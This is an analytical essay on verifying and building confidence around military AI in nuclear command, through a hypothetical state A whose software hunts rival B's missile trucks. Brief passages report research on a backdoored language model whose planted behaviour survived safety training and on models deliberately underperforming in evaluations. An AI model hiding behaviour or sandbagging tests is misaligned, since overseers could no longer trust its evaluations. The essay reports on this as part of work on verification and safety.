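In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked for this pattern across 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and economies use each technology. Wide use matters because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others.

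| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the early 1970s: several agreements | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel plants: agreements with intrusive inspections | Spacecraft since the 1970s, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the lower right of this table and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Their history of rockets gives some reason to be less certain. In 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but the same boosters and launch sites served the missile force. The Soviet Union refused the inspections the United States wanted, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By 1971 military missiles were going into silos, while space rockets had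 grown larger and still flew from well-known pads, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. The two countries then agreed to limits without inspections.

Military AI could also become easier to recognise, for instance if armed forces started running it on specialised equipment. Vaynman and Volpe considered whether distinct military uses might emerge, but argued that a rival would still need access to the system's inner workings. They are probably right about software that finds trucks, because it is a set of numbers that satellites can't observe the way they observe a silo.

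### Hard cases before AI

Rivals have also had to deal with military capabilities they couldn't count directly. Satellite images show missiles but not how many warheads each one carries. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, assumed that if a type of missile had been tested with several warheads, every missile of that type carried several. New START later let inspectors choose a missile and count its warheads under covers that hid their design. These methods worked because the owner knew the true number and could show it without revealing much else. A has no similar way to show B how many trucks its model would find.

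A large radar can warn of a missile attack or guide interceptors, and it looks much the same either way. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 dealt with this by requiring new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at once when it negotiated the treaty, so the two sides didn't need to share a motive to agree on it.

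In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The two governments could argue about the radar's purpose, but neither could dispute where it was or which way it faced. The treaty restricted the location and direction of early-warning radars so that each side could check compliance without having to judge the other's intentions. That approach does not carry over to computer programs, because a program's location does not show what it is for.

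Reassurance about the Space Shuttle was even harder. A spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the shuttle. The Americans replied that they would never use it that way, but struggled to find a way to prove it. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds in the 1980s, although the Soviet Union could at least observe every shuttle launch.

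The closest precedent for A's software is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. It depended on sensors, signal processing and skilled crews, which Moscow couldn't count from outside, and no treaty ever limited it. Washington also did little to calm Soviet fears. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986), an American study, reviewed official statements about these submarines and concluded that a reasonable analyst would infer from the statements that American forces intended to hunt them.

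Some military capabilities were therefore hard to count before AI. With the warheads and the radar, however, the owner knew the answer and only had trouble proving it. A's engineers can't fully determine what their model would find, so A can't offer complete proof even if it wants to. This is a difference of degree, because the US Navy didn't know exactly how well its tracking would work in wartime either. A's model and the navy's tracking differ more in how fast they can improve, since the navy couldn't improve its sensors and crews overnight.

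### What B would learn from opening the model

Suppose A invites B's engineers to inspect the model file on site. As Lin explains, people generally can't turn the numbers in such a file into understandable rules. B's engineers would also need to see the software around the model, because A sets the minimum score an image needs before an analyst sees it. This threshold is a single number outside the model, and A can change it in a second. A might find 40 per cent of the trucks with few false alarms at a strict threshold, or 95 per cent at a looser one if it had enough analysts to sort through the mistakes.

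Researchers are getting better at understanding how models work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys this work as of mid-2026. It concentrates on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to trace a model's behaviour to its internal computations, then test the explanation by altering those computations to see whether the behaviour changes.

One tool that needs relatively little computing power is a probe, a small program trained to detect whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. In one experiment, researchers planted a harmful behaviour in a language model, and ordinary safety training failed to remove it. In follow-up work, researchers built a probe to detect when the behaviour was about to appear. Given one case where it was about to appear and one where it wasn't, the probe scored the first higher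 more than 99 per cent of the time. B's engineers could use a similar probe to check whether A's model distinguishes missile trucks from ordinary lorries. Finding that it does would be important, but if the probe found nothing, the information might still be there in a form the probe couldn't detect.

More detailed methods try to map the chain of computation behind a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that these methods can need impractical amounts of computing power for the largest models, and that many behaviours remain unexplained. Some researchers instead study a simpler model that imitates the original and is easier to read. But two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so the original may contain a mechanism that the simpler model lacks. Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism this way is far from a useful guarantee that the original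 has none.

B's engineers might do better than this suggests, because the survey mainly covers large language models and a truck detector could be much smaller. By 2014 researchers had shown that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges and its deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. But Barez and colleagues say that large-scale studies of modern image-recognition networks remain limited. Even if B's engineers found the part of the model that responds to axles, they couldn't calculate from it how many trucks A would find in snow. So although interpretability can confirm some of B's suspicions, it can't yet give B's planners the upper limit they need.

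### How much a test can prove

B could ask for a test instead of an explanation. If a system failed once in every 1,000 trials on average, its chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. So 3,000 trials without a failure support only the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is 3 divided by the number of trials, if none of them fail.

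A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't very reassuring for A's warning software. A program that checked for an attack once a minute would make about 526,000 checks a year, so that rate would allow about 526 false alarms a year. To support a claim of at most one false alarm in ten years, the engineers would need nearly 16 million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. If the engineers used 3,000 photographs of the same 30 trucks, and the model either always found a particular truck or always missed it, they would have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be about 10 per cent.

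Above all, the trials must represent the conditions in which A would use the system. Engineers have no data from a real nuclear attack, so they must rely on simulations, which may prove little. Lin gives the example of a false alarm in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same sensor data as a real attack, so Lin thinks it would almost certainly have fooled an AI system that combined all the sensor readings. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to discover the error. A perfect score on simulated attacks therefore can't show that the software would distinguish a simulation from a real attack.

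A high score can mislead in more ordinary ways too. Barez and colleagues note that models often learn shortcuts that happen to work in a test. A model might score well by recognizing the kind of clearing where B's trucks usually park, then fail when they park elsewhere. A score also means less if the test images were in the training data.

Warning and command systems add another difficulty because each program works alongside many others. Shanahan (2025), an American lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications. He says that no current model or simulation can capture how the whole network would behave in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames essential but not sufficient. A could therefore prove to B that each program works well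 on its own and still not know how they would work together.

### Proving that a system is weak

To calm B's fears about B's trucks, A has to prove that A's software is bad at finding them. This is harder than proving that it is good. If the software finds 90 out of 100 trucks in a fair test, B knows it can find trucks, but if it finds only 20, it might still be able to do better than it did that day.

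Chance variation in the test results is a small part of the problem. With 20 successes in 100 independent trials, B's engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the software would find fewer than 30 per cent of trucks under the same conditions. They could not be that confident about a different camera, a retrained model or a better team of engineers. A's engineers might honestly report 20 per cent and then discover next year how to find 60 per cent of trucks with the same satellites.

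Some systems also perform below their ability in tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls deliberate underperformance a critical threat to the reliability of safety and capability assessments. It adds that models better at reasoning and following instructions are more susceptible. A simple truck detector doesn't reason about its tasks in a comparable way, but B would still have to trust the government that prepared the detector for the test.

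The effect of a low score therefore depends on how B plans. Suppose B's engineers accept the 20 per cent result but see a 30 per cent chance that A could soon raise it to 90. They would then expect A to find 41 per cent of the trucks on average. B wants 30 trucks to survive, so it needs 38 if it plans for the test result and 51 if it plans for the average. If it plans for the worst case, it needs 300, and the test has not reduced that number.

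### Proof that gives too much away

A might be able to provide better evidence and still refuse, because the evidence would help B in a war. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In their model, inspections must catch cheating often enough that the inspected state prefers to comply, but they mustn't reveal so much that the other state gains a large military advantage. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

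The two conditions can conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A would gain 10 by breaking a limit undetected and lose 30 if B caught it. A will comply if B's chance of catching it is above 25 per cent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 to A, so A will refuse any inspection that reduces its security by more than 5.

| What A lets B see | Chance that B detects a violation | Security cost to A |
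|---|---|---|
| Satellites and missile bases | 80% | 1 |
| Test results for the software | 15% | 3 |
| The model, its training data and live images | 60% | 20 |

The two states could agree to limit satellites and missiles, but not how well the software finds trucks. The test results are too weak to deter cheating, and full access would harm A too much.

Governments have turned down inspections for this reason. Between the world wars, France would not limit armies and air forces without inspections, but Britain feared what inspectors would find. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the French would have doubted that promise if they had learned how few forces Britain had.

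Iraq's resistance to weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War had much more serious consequences. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated it would learn how to attack him. He had good reason to fear this, because the United States was helping his domestic opponents and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons to hide, much as Acheson had taken Soviet fear of NATO as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have accepted the inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is a strong claim, since the war had several causes, but the American misreading is well documented.

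Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections. A 1987 treaty banning a whole class of medium-range missiles allowed much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Vaynman and Volpe found that states accept intrusive inspections of nuclear fuel plants because the inspectors learn little about the rest of the armed forces. West German officials in the 1960s saw a benefit in being inspected, since Moscow could confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb and would have less reason to attack.

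A's truck detector is a much less promising case. To convince B that the software misses most trucks, A would have to show which ones it misses and why. If the software failed on trucks under a certain kind of netting, B would buy more of that netting. A might accept this, since it never meant to threaten B. But the small third country could also learn about the netting, and A would then lose the capability it had paid for.

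American submarine tracking shows how exposure can weaken a military capability. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, recount that American leaders kept their success secret because they expected the Soviet Union to respond with quieter submarines. It did so after a spy ring revealed the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to follow the submarines. Green and Long observe that some capabilities, unlike tanks, work only as long as the enemy doesn't know how they work.

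*Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it with another, and if the rival might fail to find an effective countermeasure. Neither condition fits the truck detector well, because A may have only one good way to find trucks and B can hang netting within weeks.

Green and Long are mainly concerned with a state that wants to look strong. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while, by some accounts, feeding it false information about how. This may have strengthened deterrence without giving the secret away. A lacks this option because it wants to convince B of a weakness, and the details that would convince B would also help B hide. B's planners may also remember the stealth episode and wonder whether A's technical data is genuine.

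Honest proof could even make some people in B more afraid. If A convincingly showed that its software finds half the trucks, a planner who had assumed 90 per cent could cut the order from 300 to 60. A colleague who had assumed 5 per cent and thought 32 trucks were enough would have to raise that number to 60.

### Does opacity restrain the attacker too?

A's engineers can't be sure what their software would do in a real attack, which should make A's leaders reluctant to risk their country on it. This is a serious objection to the whole argument, because B is in danger only if A is willing to attack. If A hunts stand-in trucks in 30 realistic exercises and never fails, it can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent failure rate, its chance of destroying all 100 of B's trucks would be about 1 in 38,000 if failures were independent. Even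 after 3,000 flawless exercises, there could still be a 10 per cent chance that at least one truck would survive, and more if a single flaw in the software could affect many trucks at once.

Secrecy increases the doubt. Holmes (2020), responding to Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, argues that a completely secret weapon may perform badly in war because its users can't practise with it under realistic conditions. If A hides its targeting system so well that its own missile crews rarely use it, A's president has another reason to distrust it.

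In the hedging calculation, B's analysts put the threat at 0.4 per cent, assuming a 2 per cent chance that A would attack if it could. If A's doubts about its own software cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, the threat falls to 0.1 per cent. That is at the threshold for the netting, which costs only money, so B may still want it. But it is well below the threshold for launch on warning, which could itself start a war, so A's doubts are a good argument against that policy.

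B can take comfort from those doubts as long as A's leaders recognise them, would regard even a few surviving missiles as a disaster and believe they can safely wait. Automation bias would undermine the first condition, and Shanahan worries that leaders may not even know that AI has shaped the information they see. A president may see a map with 100 confirmed targets and never hear about the 30 exercises behind it. American interest in damage limitation casts doubt on the second condition, because a government that only wants to reduce its losses can tolerate an unreliable system.

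A crisis can make leaders stop believing that waiting is safe. Suppose A's leaders see a 30 per cent chance that a first strike would fail and bring nuclear retaliation, and only a 0.1 per cent chance that B will attack this year. Striking is then about 300 times as dangerous as waiting. But if they come to believe in a crisis that B is 40 per cent likely to fire within hours, striking looks safer, even though they trust the software no more than before. This comparison is biased towards striking, because it assumes that a successful strike would do A no harm. Opacity therefore protects B less in a crisis, when B most needs protection, than it does in peacetime.

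A's doubts about its own targeting system also do little to stop B from fearing a first strike. Rendall and colleagues point out that such fear, even if unjustified, can make a state quick to fire in a crisis. B can't observe A's doubts any better than it can observe the software. A may also prefer to hide them, because a targeting system that its own leaders distrust is of little use for pressuring other states.

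A can reduce some of its uncertainty in peacetime without B noticing. Each time its software predicts where a truck will be, A can check the prediction against the next satellite image. Ten predictions a day would give it 3,650 trials a year on B's real trucks in real weather, though many would involve the same trucks on the same roads. A would still not have tested its missiles against trucks that were trying to escape, or its communications under attack. But it would know far more than B about how well its tracking works, and tracking is one of the steps that machine learning improves most. B could keep A less certain by saving some routes and camouflage for wartime, but its crews would then have little practice using them.

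## Choosing and checking measures of reassurance

A can't prove how few of B's trucks its software would find, but it can address B's other fears. It could move some missiles away from the border, tell B about exercises in advance, or promise that a person will always decide whether to launch. Diplomats use the term confidence-building measures for voluntary steps like these, meant to reduce fear and misreading between rivals. Some of the options below are older forms of arms control that would bind A more tightly.

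| Measure | Fear it addresses | What B could check | Cost to A | How failure would show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | A machine starts a war | Published doctrine and laws | Gives up automated launch | A leak or an accident | Political statements |
| Keeping missiles at a distance | A quick strike on the trucks | Vehicles at bases | Weaker defence of allies | Missiles back in the zone | None; a related treaty ended in 2019 |
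| Limits on satellites | Constant tracking | Numbers and orbits | Less coverage of other countries | New launches or bought images | None |
| Notice of exercises | A drill mistaken for an attack | Whether movements match notices | Reveals dates | Unannounced movements | Exists for some missile tests |
| Restraint towards command networks | Orders never arrive | Intrusions into B's own network | Lost intelligence | B finds an intruder | Partial precedent from 1989 |
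| Incident rules and hotlines | A chance encounter escalates | Conduct at sea | Less freedom to manoeuvre | Collisions or unanswered calls | Exist; AI versions proposed |
| Fail-safe reviews | A's systems fail | That a review took place | Money and awkward findings | Accidents | Exist; AI versions proposed |
| Costly unilateral steps | A is hostile | Withdrawn weapons | Lost capability | Weapons quietly return | Tried in 1991 |
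| Sharing an algorithm | Software misreads B | The copy's answers | B learns to fool it | A acts differently from the copy | None |
| Proof from hardware | A secretly changes its software | Signed records from chips | Expense and intrusion | Tampered or unregistered chips | Design proposals |

### Pledges of human control

In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that people should control the decision itself. The 2022 wording is broader because it seems to also cover the officers and machines that inform a leader. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the agreement with China "a valuable first step".

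Russia has taken no clear official position. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces as saying that replacing a human in the decision is "currently impractical". He was judging today's technology and could revise his view.

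The UN General Assembly's broader resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies to that effect. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those against. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, but that it gives governments a place to keep discussing the subject.

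Three of the states that voted no had already promised human control, so the vote is better evidence of their attitude to international rules than of their launch procedures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation objecting to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it feared would lead to centralised global control of the technology. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against a general resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

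By late 2026 the pledges were still political statements. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that governments have not agreed on definitions and have no way to hold each other to account. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russian opposition weakened the result.

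Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the pledge because it might seem to legitimise a human decision to use them. According to Su and colleagues, this is why the United States left the principle out of a declaration on military AI that it asked other countries to support in 2023.

The phrase "in the loop" is also vague. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. A person still decides, but knows only what is in the machine's reports. B could read A's doctrine without learning that A's system worked this way.

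Even a perfect pledge would do little to reassure B about its trucks. If B sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a deliberate disarming attack and a 0.01 per cent chance that A's machines will start a war by themselves, complete trust in the pledge would remove only the second risk. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) similarly points out that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, none of which requires a machine to make the final decision.

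### Keeping missiles at a distance

A can do more to limit how quickly it could hit the trucks than to limit its ability to find them. In the earlier example, an attack with A's spare W88 warheads would leave B with 167 of its 300 trucks. If A also had cruise missiles near the border, it might need only one for each remaining truck. In that case, 138 missiles would leave B with 29 trucks, one fewer than the 30 it wants.

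A could therefore agree not to deploy land-based missiles within 1,000 km of the trucks' patrol area if they can reach it. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would then need more than an hour to arrive, and a truck could move 44 km in that time. The limit should cover conventional missiles too, since they might also destroy a truck from very close range.

B would first compare satellite pictures of A's bases with a list provided by A. It could then send inspectors at short notice. Suppose 20 sites inside the zone are large enough to hide missiles, and B may visit six of them a year, chosen at random. If each launch vehicle carries four missiles, A needs 35 vehicles to bring in 138 missiles. If no site can hide more than ten vehicles, A has to use at least four sites, and the inspectors have about a 79 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them within a year.

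A smaller violation would be easier to hide. If A put ten vehicles at one site, it would have a 70 per cent chance of escaping inspection that year, but the 40 missiles on them would still leave B with 127 trucks. B only needs to catch violations large enough to matter. Its inspectors would be looking for big vehicles, so A wouldn't have to show them any software.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did something similar by banning American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, but it ended in 2019. A new limit would be hard to negotiate in the western Pacific, where American forces are adding mobile missile launchers. China would welcome the launchers' removal, but American allies might think the United States was abandoning them.

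Ships and aircraft can return within hours or days, so a distance limit would mainly give B some warning. Submarines, however, could cross the line without B noticing.

### Limiting what A can see

Limiting satellites would cap what the software could achieve. If a truck's position is useful for ten minutes and A's satellites photograph each truck once an hour, even perfect software could give A a usable position for only about 17 trucks in 100 at any moment. Retraining the model couldn't raise that number, although software that predicted a truck's route might keep an old position useful for longer.

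B can track satellites from the ground and work out how often they pass overhead. MacDonald's simulations suggested that continuous tracking by radar satellites would need 50 or more of them, so a limit of 25, for instance, would leave a wide margin. If A broke the limit, B would see the launches and probably have months to respond.

The limit would have to cover private satellites, or A could buy the missing pictures. Drones would need a separate rule. A would also see less of shipping and of the small third country it bought the software to watch. The United States plans to build a constellation of radar satellites, which suggests that it doesn't want such a limit.

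### Notices, exercises and command networks

If B tells A that 40 trucks will leave their garrisons on Tuesday for a five-day exercise, A has less reason to fear an attack when its software reports their departure. B needn't reveal the trucks' routes for A to check that about 40 leave on Tuesday and later return. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other at least a day before launching a long-range missile.

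Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people who monitor for attacks. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and raised an alarm that reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but the radar crews had not received the message.

Notices have two less obvious drawbacks. They tell A's engineers when the trucks were on exercise, which helps them train software to recognise one. They also make any unannounced movement more alarming. If B has given notice of every dispersal for ten years and then sends out its trucks without warning in a crisis, A will be more frightened than if B had never given notice. B could reduce this danger by agreeing with A in advance on a short message that means it is dispersing as a precaution.

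If A agreed not to interfere with B's command networks, that would address B's fear that its orders won't get through. In a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities, the United States and the Soviet Union barred their forces from interfering with each other's command networks in ways that could harm people or equipment. But that agreement was written for forces operating near each other in peacetime, and a promise about hacking is much harder to check. B can search its own network, but if it finds an intruder, it may not know who sent it or whether the aim was spying or sabotage.

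A would give up valuable intelligence by staying out. B could make the promise easier to keep by moving its nuclear communications off the networks its conventional forces use. A could then attack those networks in a war without cutting B's communications with its missiles. A promise between two nuclear states also wouldn't bind anyone else. Su and colleagues note that in 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones, some with AI guidance, damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers.

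### What the end of New START removed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, required regular data exchanges and prohibited interference with the satellites each used to monitor the other. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the two countries had already lost most of the treaty's practical benefit before it expired in February 2026. Its expiry ended the legal limits and the arrangement under which inspectors could have returned.

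The treaty did not cover AI, but warhead counts are important to a planner who is worried about AI. B's estimate that 167 trucks would survive assumes that A has 600 W88s it can deliver in ten minutes. If B can no longer rule out 900, and A still aims 200 at silos, the other 700 could cover 233 trucks and only 67 would survive. B's worst case would then have 100 fewer surviving trucks, even though B had learned nothing new about A's software.

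Perry World House doubts that governments could rebuild this kind of arms control for three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions. In May 2026, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement on a final document.

### Rules for encounters

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. One rule barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming their weapons at each other. Naval officers met regularly to discuss violations. The agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other was doing.

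Su and colleagues propose drawing on this agreement and the 1989 one to write rules for military activities that use AI. Their two examples of what such rules might cover are a trial by Australia, Britain and the United States that applied AI to sonar data to help track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese satellite's radar images of an American naval base. They also suggest rules for uncrewed underwater vehicles, building on a voluntary 2014 code for naval encounters that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

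Rules for underwater encounters would be harder to enforce than those for surface ships. If A promised that its drones wouldn't follow B's missile submarines, one of B's captains who noticed a drone behind him could complain only by revealing roughly where he had been. He might slip away and say nothing instead, and A's admirals might never learn that their drone had broken the rule.

A hotline can help after an incident. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 and agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues suggest similar links for AI-related operations and think India and Pakistan might find one particularly useful. If B's warning software reported a launch, A could say that it had fired nothing, but an attacker would say that too. The call would help more if A could point to something B could check, such as a notice A had sent the day before.

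Su and colleagues' SIPRI report also calls for an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, perhaps including any uncrewed craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. They think no such system is in operation yet. Russia's Poseidon drone would immediately test the ban, because Russia would have to abandon it or show that a person stayed in control of it across thousands of kilometres of ocean. The report also recommends that nuclear states publish declarations about how they use AI, which the UN Security Council could endorse.

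### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of everything that might lead to an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear launch. The United States has carried out one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct reviews that account for AI, because earlier reviewers may have assumed that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

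Reviewers could test A's warning software by loading a realistic training tape, as someone did by accident in 1979, and seeing whether anyone realised the attack was not real. They could disconnect a satellite and check whether the software reported the gap or filled it with a guess. They could also ask officers to work for a day without the software, to find out whether they still knew how.

By Lin's criteria, a use of AI is safer if a mistake would do little harm, if people have time to review the answer and can compare it with a known truth, and if the rest of the system keeps working without AI. Predicting when a pump will fail does well on all of these, while judging in three minutes whether a rival intends to attack does badly. The Arms Control Association also wants technical talks about "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading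 to nuclear escalation.

B would see little of A's review, since A is unlikely to publish a list of its weaknesses, but B would still benefit. If the review halved the number of false warnings in A's system, and A's officers became no more likely to believe the rest, the danger to B from those warnings would also halve, even if B never heard about the review. Most of the other measures work only if the rival believes in them.

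Allies could go further and share methods. Su and colleagues cite past cooperation between nuclear states on permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. A state can benefit from sharing the idea for such a device even with a rival, because a rival with secure weapons is less dangerous to everyone.

### Steps that an aggressor would avoid

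B learns more from a reassurance measure if an expansionist A would be reluctant to take it. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is expansionist. A peaceful A would give a speech about its good intentions 95 per cent of the time, and an expansionist A would do so 90 per cent of the time, so the speech should lower B's estimate only to 19 per cent. If a peaceful A would withdraw its missiles from the border 40 per cent of the time and an expansionist A only 5 per cent, a withdrawal should lower the estimate to 3 per cent.

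In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most of their overseas bases and from surface ships, and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts about a week later, and the two leaders did not arrange any inspections. The exchange removed thousands of weapons faster than a treaty could have, but American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises, and without inspections the two countries had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

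A could make a comparable offer today by lengthening the time it needs to launch. The Arms Control Association recommends that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A longer launch time would ease B's fear of a war started by a false alarm, but it would be risky for a state that doubts its forces would survive an attack. Such a state should probably protect its trucks better before it slows its launch procedures.

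### Lending the rival an algorithm

A might also give B a copy of the software that advises A's leaders in a crisis. B could enter its planned moves, such as sending 40 trucks into the forest, and see whether the program classified them as preparation for war. If it did, B could change its plan or warn A about the program.

B could test the copy as often as it liked, but it couldn't be sure that A's leaders used the same version or relied on it. B could also use the copy to learn how to deceive the program. If the program raised an alarm whenever ten or more trucks left in one day, B could send out nine a day and have 90 in the forest after ten days without setting off the alarm.

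No nuclear state has publicly offered a rival such a program. Sharing data would be less risky than sharing the algorithm, because it would let B see what A's sensors had detected without showing how A's software would interpret it. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange warning data on missile launches, but it never opened.

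### Proof from the chips

Some researchers hope hardware could solve part of the problem. In *Part III*, the last of a series of reports for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips that would each carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could produce verifiable records of what the chip had computed, or block operations that would break agreed rules. A could use such chips to show B that it had not replaced last month's model with a retrained one.

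The chips wouldn't show how many trucks the model could find. They would also require more cooperation than rivals usually achieve. Aarne and Petrie say governments would need a design they all trusted, inspectors in the factories and a register of relevant chips. If the two sides couldn't agree on a design, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. The security hardware might then add 10 per cent to the cost of a chip instead of 5 per cent.

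Inspectors would examine a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 of them, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With ten tampered chips, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Missing so few may be acceptable for an agreement about training the largest AI models, which takes huge numbers of chips, but a truck detector might run on a handful. Aarne and Petrie also think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, which would be powerful enough for many image-recognition programs. Their proposal is therefore better suited to controlling the most advanced AI than to calming B's fears about its trucks.

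### Are unverified promises worth having?

Lin argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", because a determined state could disguise what its programs were for. He concludes that governments should concentrate on managing the risks of their own systems rather than rely on mutual promises to give up such capabilities. Su and colleagues quote critics who say that pledges of human control provide "little more than an illusion of safety" unless they come with benchmarks and rules.

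False reassurance could be dangerous for B. B might believe a promise by A not to look for its trucks, and cut its force from 300 to 60. If A then broke the promise and found 90 per cent of the trucks, only six would survive. Pledges can also use up diplomatic attention. Governments may settle on the easy pledge that a person should decide on a launch, and never discuss satellites and missiles.

Perry World House argues for modest agreements. Although AI changes quickly, armed forces take years to absorb it, so an agreement reached now could still be useful for some time. Companies also publish many of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to without exposing secret programmes. The point about slow absorption is more convincing for command networks than for image analysis, where A might only have to update software its analysts already use. In November 2026 Perry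 World House launched a project to look for AI–nuclear measures that Beijing and a range of American leaders might accept.

B needs to check a promise more closely when A could gain more by breaking it. In the earlier example, A would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, so B needed a better than 25 per cent chance of catching it. A would gain very little by secretly letting a machine launch its missiles, because its leaders would lose control of them. If that gain is 1, B needs a chance just above 3 per cent. But if a secret ability to find B's trucks is worth 90 to A, B needs a chance above 75 per cent. States can therefore keep a pledge of human control with hardly any verification, but nobody knows how to verify a promise not to hunt for trucks nearly closely enough.

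B can still use a promise it can't check, as long as it doesn't rely on that promise to protect its trucks. It could keep its netting and all 300 trucks, and treat A's promise as a reason to put off launch on warning. B would still have the trucks if A was lying, and if A was telling the truth, B would have avoided adding a 0.5 per cent chance every year of starting a nuclear war by mistake.
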